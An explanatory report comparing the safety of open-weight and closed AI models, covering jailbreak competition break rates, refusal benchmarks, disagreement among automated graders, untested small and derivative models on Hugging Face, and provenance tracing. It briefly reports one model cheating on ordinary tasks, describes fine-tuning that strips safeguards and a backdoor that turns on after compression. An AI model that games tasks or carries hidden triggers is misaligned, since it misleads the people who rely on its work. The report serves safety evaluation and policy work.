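In November, Gray Swan held a public competition to break models' safeguards. More than 4,500 people sent 5.7 million messages, 2.8% of which succeeded. The participants didn't know which model they were attacking, so a model's reputation couldn't influence how hard they tried.

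Attempts to break OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Terra succeeded 0.3% of the time, the lowest rate of any model tested. The highest rate was 11.4%, for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron family. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models also did worst in a tracker of how leading models behave as agents. HELM Safety's scores from May 2026 mostly show the same pattern.

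In 2025, *aiXamine* found that some open-weight models matched or beat closed ones on safety. The benchmark covers much more than resistance to misuse, and it counted DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, as proprietary. Even so, its results undermine the claim that a model with public weights must answer less safely.

Closed models also vary widely when tested with the same method. In Gray Swan's test of safeguards against chemical weapons requests, a single attempt succeeded 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% against GPT-6.2 Astra. In another Gray Swan test, Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of ordinary tasks, compared with 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The four closed models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* had differed even more in July.

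On balance, the best-protected closed services seem safer than typical open-weight models in their original form. This doesn't mean that closed models in general are safer, or that every open-weight model is as easy to misuse as the weakest one.

### Why do the results disagree?

Some results seem to conflict only because the testers compared different models. MiniMax ranked near the top in the terrorism pilot but last in Arena's test five months later. The two tests covered different requests, and the models in Arena's test could use tools. MiniMax also publishes several models, so a buyer can't predict from one good result how the next release will behave.

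The measured gap depends just as much on which closed models are tested. In CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, the best closed model was 36 points ahead of it on ExploitBench. In a joint British and American test two weeks later, the leading American models averaged 52 points more than GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. GLM-5.2's own score rose only slightly, from 21.4% to 24.4%, so most of the change in the gap came from the closed models.

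Test results can also go out of date within months. By December, anyone still relying on K3's July failures would have underestimated its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The number of attempts explains other differences. If every message in Gray Swan's competition had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 25 messages for a 95% chance of breaking Nemotron at least once, and about 1,000 for GPT-6.1 Terra. GPT-6.1 Terra takes more effort to break, but a 0.3% success rate per message doesn't make it secure if the attacker can keep trying without losing the account.

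Messages in a real competition aren't independent, and attackers aren't equally skilled. About three-quarters of the participants never succeeded, although participants sent more than 1,200 messages each on average. A break rate averaged over everyone therefore underestimates what the best attackers can do. CAISI partly avoids this problem by trying many known jailbreaks and reporting the most effective one for each model.

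Filters also make open-weight and closed models harder to compare. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index covering 56 models on 1 December. The testers send requests to closed models through the developers' services but run open-weight models on local machines without separate filters, because a motivated attacker would use them that way.

The index also gives models credit for answering harmless requests, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. The index is a sensible way to compare what attackers face, but not how well developers trained their models.

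CAISI did much the same in its safeguard tests, in which the Claude and GPT models had their usual filters and GLM-5.2 had none. The filters might account for much of the gap in biology, but CAISI would have to repeat those tests on the closed models with the filters off to find out. The joint test of Kimi K3 instead used Moonshot's own service. K3 still attempted the attacks, so hosting a model doesn't guarantee that anything will block dangerous work.

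Refusal tests are harder to grade than hacking tests, because a person or a model has to interpret the answers, while a program can usually check whether a hacking attack worked. Cisco used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, both to attack the models and to judge the results. A stronger attacker might have succeeded more often, and a better judge might have rejected some answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo counted as successes, so the reported success rates could be too low or too high.

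The security company clsecuritylabs had AI models from three developers grade the same 86 records of possible safeguard failures. The scores were 41.9% with Anthropic's model, 43.0% with Meta's and 67.1% with Google's. The company sells verification, so it has an interest in showing that other people's grading is unreliable. But Nguyen and colleagues found an even larger effect when they compared a crude grader with a stricter one. Differences of 10 or 20 points between studies that use different graders may therefore not mean much.

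### Is it the openness or the developer?

Arena's results are the clearest sign that compliance depends on the developer. All 15 models had open weights and received the same requests, but compliance ranged from 3.6% to 44.2%, so openness can't explain the difference. The spread among closed models in Gray Swan's tests supports the same conclusion.

Comparing models from the same developer can control for some of these differences. For example, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and its closed o4-mini resisted known jailbreaks about equally well. This is only one pair of models, both from 2025, but it suggests that a developer can release an open-weight model whose refusals are about as strong as those of its closed models.

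The developer's country doesn't explain the pattern very well either. In Cisco's tests of long conversations, Meta's Llama ranked near the bottom, well below Z.AI's GLM. In Arena's test, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came second and MiniMax last, although both developers are Chinese.

Cisco attributes the differences partly to what developers emphasise. Google and OpenAI described safety work on their models, which did relatively well in conversations. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't address safety or security in their technical reports, and their models did poorly. Meta had taken some steps against malicious retraining but expected companies that used Llama to add protections suited to their own products. Cisco's explanation is plausible, but eight models are too few to establish it.

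A developer's record can also change, so labelling a whole family of models safe or unsafe can hide changes in risk. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* tracked a risk score for a year, combining models' dangerous abilities and their safety. Scores for GPT and Claude stayed low throughout. Scores for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax in hacking, biology and chemistry rose early and then fell, while the closed Grok models became much riskier on measures of loss of control.

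Openness might still have an indirect effect, because a developer may see less point in spending money on refusals that users can remove. Meta's approach to Llama could reflect that reasoning, or a belief that businesses need different safeguards. A proper test would compare several pairs of similar models, each pair consisting of an open-weight and a closed model from the same developer, with all filters turned off.

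It is much easier to establish the direct effect of openness, which is that people who download a model can remove its safeguards. Vonk puts the cost of doing so for GLM-5.3 at about $1,200. A company choosing a model for its staff has good reason to prefer one that helps with 3.6% of dangerous requests over one that helps with 44.2%, but that difference would matter much less to a criminal with $1,200 and some expertise.

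## What remains unmeasured in the models people download?

The open-weight models that governments and security companies test are mostly new and very large. The most downloaded ones are small, and many are years old. Hundreds of thousands of others are derivatives, modified copies that someone has uploaded, and the original model's test results can be a poor guide to how they behave.

### Small models and old ones

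*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks downloads of about 1,500 open-weight language models from Hugging Face. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of the downloads.

| Parameters | Most-downloaded model | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| under 1 billion | Qwen3-0.6B | 108 million |
| 1–5 billion | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | 206.8 million |
| 7–9 billion | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 152.4 million |
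| 10–50 billion | gpt-oss-20b | 68.3 million |
| 50–100 billion | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 21.6 million |
| 100–250 billion | gpt-oss-120b | 37.8 million |
| over 250 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | 24.8 million |

*Totals from Lambert and Brand as of 23 May 2026.*

The ten most popular models with more than 250 billion parameters had about 119 million downloads in total. Four small models each had more than that.

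The models people download most are different from the ones they talk about most, though running totals also favour older models, which have had longer to collect downloads. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarises a report Hugging Face published in August, none of the 25 most-downloaded models came out in 2026, and 13 dated from 2022. Only one of the 25 was also among the 25 with the most likes.

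That report put models under 1 billion parameters at 83% of all downloads, and those above 100 billion at 1%. These figures overstate the neglect because they include programs such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns text into numbers for search. It can't answer questions, so it doesn't need testing for whether it refuses dangerous ones. Lambert and Brand exclude such programs, so their 75% is the better guide.

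Researchers do test small language models. Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, tried 94 hijacking attacks and 73 jailbreaks on ten models with one to seven billion parameters, the kind that universities and small companies run on their own machines. The models behaved very differently, and some gave no response to certain prompts. The researchers counted this as safe, though a shop might consider it a failure if its chat assistant stopped answering. They also tried five lightweight defences that don't require retraining, which stopped simple attacks but repeatedly failed against long prompts full of reasoning.

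The models in this small study had more downloads than those in CAISI's tests, the American government's main series. Five of the study's ten models together had about 233 million downloads by May, assuming the researchers used the usual chat versions. Of the eight Chinese models CAISI has assessed, only DeepSeek R1 and its May 2025 update appear in Lambert and Brand's lists, with about 34 million downloads. The other six had too few downloads to make the lists or hadn't come out yet.

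CAISI is looking for dangerous abilities, which a model with one billion parameters is unlikely to have, so its choices make sense for that purpose.

### Thirty per cent of models, twenty per cent of downloads

Suppose people use only ten open-weight models, with 100 million downloads in total, and testers have examined three new flagships with 10, 6 and 4 million downloads. The testers have then covered 30% of the models but only 20% of the downloads.

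Testing either a small model with 35 million downloads or another flagship with 2 million downloads next would raise coverage by model to 40%. Coverage by downloads would rise to 55% with the small model but only 22% with the flagship.

Testers who want to protect ordinary users should begin with the popular small models, but those looking for new hacking skills should still test the flagships, so a single coverage figure can't serve both purposes.

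### Why a download isn't a user

The 20% in this example would measure use only if every download led to the same amount of use, and a download might lead to none.

To avoid counting every file in a large model, Hugging Face counts requests for a few selected ones, such as a settings file. Friedman explains in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that the count includes both requests to fetch such a file and requests only for information about it. Hugging Face doesn't exclude requests from automated systems or combine repeat requests from one person. A program that checks for a new version every time it starts could therefore add many "downloads" without copying the weights again.

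People and programs downloaded all-MiniLM-L6-v2 1.55 billion times in seven months of 2026. Hugging Face had 13 million users in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026), so that is about 120 downloads per user. People can download most models without an account, but many of the downloads were probably automated.

Hugging Face's download count can also be far lower than the number of people using a model, since a hosting company may serve millions of people from a single download. The count leaves out copies downloaded from other sites, such as ModelScope in China.

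A model's downloads can differ widely from its use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hosted models. Meta's Llama family had dropped out of OpenRouter's monthly top ten by August 2025, yet it was second in total downloads in March 2026. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, handled 27.2% of the text processed by OpenRouter's leading open-weight models the next month, with no matching surge in downloads. Lambert and Brand say that all the available measures of use are strongly correlated with downloads. Their data supports this for broad trends, such as the shift from American to Chinese models, but it is risky to assume the same for any one model.

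The download figures for gpt-oss-120b, at least, agree fairly well. Lambert and Brand's total averages nearly 4 million a month between the model's release and May 2026, close to Casper and colleagues' figure of more than 3 million.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) still treats cleaned download data as the most reliable measure available. It counts only downloads made within a year of a model's creation, which keeps very old models from dominating the totals. This helps show which new models are becoming popular, but it leaves out people still using a two-year-old model, who are the most likely to be running a model that testers have stopped examining.

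### Hundreds of thousands of derivatives

By August 2026, Hugging Face had 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, according to a passage from its report quoted by Constellation Research. Google's models had 82,506 derivatives. People were adding about 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. Roughly in line with that rate, the Qwen total had passed 170,000 by the end of November, according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026) ("Hugging Face report") from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

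Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in August that there were more than 300,000 derivatives, nearly twice Hugging Face's figure. The two companies may define a derivative differently. Lambert and Brand, for example, exclude derivatives with five downloads or fewer and copies merely repackaged to run on a home computer.

Many people run a repackaged copy of a model instead of the original, and these copies are easy to overlook. GGUF is a file format for running models on ordinary computers, usually in compressed form. The AI Wire reports that Hugging Face had 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Qwen itself had published 54. Volunteers and other companies made the rest.

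Most derivatives are rarely downloaded. About 86% of all models on Hugging Face have had fewer than 200 downloads, so untested derivatives reach fewer people than their huge number suggests. But a few are as popular as famous originals. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had 24.7 million downloads by May, almost exactly as many as DeepSeek R1. DeepSeek made it by training a much smaller Qwen model on answers from R1, so tests of R1 don't apply to it.

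Jaiswal and colleagues list two of their models as DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. R1 itself has 671 billion, and DeepSeek's models of those smaller sizes are Qwen models trained on R1's answers. A reader could easily mistake the smaller models' results for R1's.

A derivative can also do a lot of harm without being popular. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Tests of the original models wouldn't have revealed how people were using these modified copies.

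### Three changes that can spoil a score

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training material is harmless, as Hossain and colleagues found with Llama 3 8B. Deliberate changes can have a much larger effect. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, the two derivatives without safeguards each complied with at least 89% of requests. The original developers' results would have badly misled anyone who relied on them for those two models.

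A compressed model can keep its abilities while its refusals change. Compression often does little damage to a model's abilities, and CAISI's compressed copy of GLM-5.2 matched two of Z.ai's published scores.

Compression can even be part of an attack. In 2024 Kazuki Egashira and colleagues showed that someone could prepare a model that behaves normally at full precision but writes insecure code after compression. A tester who checked the uploaded model would find nothing wrong, and a user who compressed it would unknowingly trigger the insecure behaviour. The attack requires a skilled and malicious uploader, so it doesn't justify distrusting every compressed model, but it is a good reason to test the compressed version that people will run.

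A system prompt is a set of instructions that a business gives the model before the customer's first message, such as "You are an assistant for a security company." A new one doesn't change the weights, but it can affect what the model agrees to do because it can supply a reason for every request that follows. In the terrorism pilot, changing the reason stated in the request itself more than doubled compliance. A system prompt could have a larger or smaller effect, or it could make a model refuse more.

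Developers often make several of these changes to the same model. A company might fine-tune a model on its customer emails, compress it to save money and then write a long system prompt. Even if each change has a small effect, nobody can be sure the combined effect is small without testing the finished product.

### What the model pages leave out

Someone who finds a derivative on Hugging Face would normally look for test results on its page, known as a model card. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 of these cards and found that uploaders filled in the section on training most often and the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact least often.

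That study is old for this field, and its evaluation sections cover tests of all kinds, so a card that reports a mathematics score would count as having an evaluation. The share of cards with a safety test must therefore be lower than the share with any evaluation, but the study doesn't say how much lower.

Newer reviews have looked at safety more closely, though mainly in prominent models. Most of the 37 model families in RAND's 2026 review met none of its four criteria for evaluating open-weight models, even though their developers are large enough to have safety staff. A student who uploads a fine-tuned Qwen model has much less reason to write up a jailbreak test, and probably hasn't run one.

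Even basic facts about the models people download can be missing. *Economies of Open Intelligence* started with sizes for only 23.6% of the models in its data and reached 98% by estimating most of the rest. Someone who can't find out a model's size is unlikely to learn how well it resists hijacking.

### What is the company actually running?

In a November 2026 report, the chairs of two House committees found that Chinese open-weight models were widespread in American business but hard to track, even though the chairs could obtain documents and briefings from companies. Tracking these models is probably harder for most buyers, who can't demand internal documents from a supplier.

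Suppose a hotel chain buys a booking assistant built on Qwen3-8B, which the supplier has fine-tuned, compressed and renamed. The hotel's security staff won't find the new name in any ranking. If the supplier tells them the assistant is "based on Qwen", they still don't know which of hundreds of Qwen models it uses. Even if they learn that it is Qwen3-8B, the published results are for the model before the supplier fine-tuned and compressed it.

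Choosing an American supplier doesn't rule out a Chinese base model. The AI Wire reports that most American open-weight releases with more than 100 billion parameters in 2026 build on Chinese models. The chairs were concerned about China, but avoiding Chinese models doesn't help much with safety testing, because a renamed and modified Llama is just as hard to look up.

The missing information also makes it harder to learn from failures. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers struggle to follow where downloaded models spread and what people do with them, because there are no central logs of their use. If the hotel's assistant reveals guests' addresses, the hotel might report a data breach without mentioning the model, or without knowing which one it was. Anyone who later counted incidents by model would miss that breach.

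Such counts could mislead buyers. An open-weight model with no reported incidents may be safe, or it may have caused several that nobody traced to it. The attacks on South Korean banks are known to have involved a DeepSeek model only because someone identified the attacker's tool.

A large company can fill some of these gaps by testing the exact version it runs, with its own system prompt. It is better placed to do this than a customer of a closed service, because the weights won't change unless the company changes them. But its results usually stay private, so other companies have to repeat the tests.

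### Could someone test thousands of models?

Casper and colleagues call for coordinated testing of thousands of open-weight models. Researchers have already done this for ability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combines scores for about 5,000 models with new tests of at least 2,000 more. The scores all come from the same six benchmarks, which cover skills such as mathematics, science and following instructions but do not test safety.

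The researchers also estimated, for each level of computing that went into the original model, the score that only the top 2% of models beat after fine-tuning. By choosing carefully which models to test, they got nearly the same estimates with about 20% of the testing budget.

This approach could help a government estimate what a skilled person can get out of models of a given size. The estimates stayed fairly accurate over time on four of the six benchmarks, but newer models kept exceeding the old limits in mathematics. Models' hacking ability has also risen quickly, so limits based on last year's models would probably be too low.

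Sampling doesn't work as well for safeguards, because a buyer needs to know how well one particular Qwen derivative refuses dangerous requests. If testers didn't sample that derivative, results from the best 2% of derivatives can't show whether someone has removed its refusals.

Testing every derivative may be more affordable than it sounds. Suppose a simple refusal test of a small model takes one hour on an accelerator that costs $2 an hour to rent. Testing 200 new Qwen derivatives a day would cost:

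200 × 365 × $2 = $146,000 a year

Tampering evaluations would cost much more. Hossain and colleagues used nine kinds of modification with up to 40 settings each, or up to 360 runs per model. At the same invented price, that would cost about $53 million a year. There is little reason to repeat all of this for every derivative, because a tampering evaluation of the original already gives a fair idea of what people could turn it into. A sensible programme would test the originals thoroughly and give the derivatives a quick refusal check.

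The rental cost also excludes the hardest part of the work, which is getting each model to run properly so that its answers are meaningful. This is difficult because models on Hugging Face come in many designs and formats. Staff would also need to check the automated judge, and large derivatives would cost far more than $2 each to test.

Testers could save effort by starting with the most popular models. About 1.5% of the models on Hugging Face, or roughly 44,000, receive 99.2% of the downloads, and many of these aren't language models and wouldn't need this kind of test. But someone who wants a model for a crime might choose one with 50 downloads, which a programme that went strictly by popularity would never test. Testers should therefore set aside part of their budget for obscure models whose names or descriptions advertise missing safeguards.

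Quick tests would be especially useful to Hugging Face. Casper and colleagues note that sites like it can struggle to find and remove models that break their rules. Testing models at upload could flag suspicious ones for a person to review, although an uploader who knew the questions could train a model to pass.

### Tracing where a model came from

Testers usually learn which model a derivative was built from by reading a label on its page. Lambert and Brand rely on these labels for their counts. Honest uploaders have good reason to fill in the label, but someone who wants to hide a model's origin can leave it out.

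Two models that share an ancestor usually have similar weights, and Casper and colleagues describe methods that use these similarities to reconstruct a family tree or to test whether developers trained two models independently. A hotel's technical staff could use such methods to find out that a renamed model came from Qwen3-8B, and therefore which known weaknesses to look for, but they still wouldn't know whether fine-tuning had fixed those weaknesses or made them worse.

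The method also needs the weights, and a supplier that runs the model on its own servers doesn't have to show them to the hotel. It can also miss part of a model's history. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a comparison of weights should point to Qwen, whose weights DeepSeek started from, but it wouldn't point to R1, which generated the answers the model learned from.

A watermark could help identify a model when its weights can't be inspected. A developer can train a model to give an unusual response to a secret phrase, so that anyone who knows the phrase can recognise the model through a chat window. Other watermarks change how the software picks each word, but someone who runs an open-weight model can switch that software off. Watermarks inside the weights are harder to remove, though developers still struggle to make one that is hard to notice and survives further training. A watermark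 also has to be added before the model is released, so it wouldn't help identify the many millions of copies of Llama and Qwen already downloaded.

Developers could also publish cryptographic records that show how they trained a model but don't reveal the data. Each company that modified the model would have to add its own record, and a supplier with something to hide would not take part. A large buyer could refuse to buy a model without these records. A smaller buyer can at least ask the supplier for the exact name of the original model, a list of the changes made to it, and the results of tests run after the last change.
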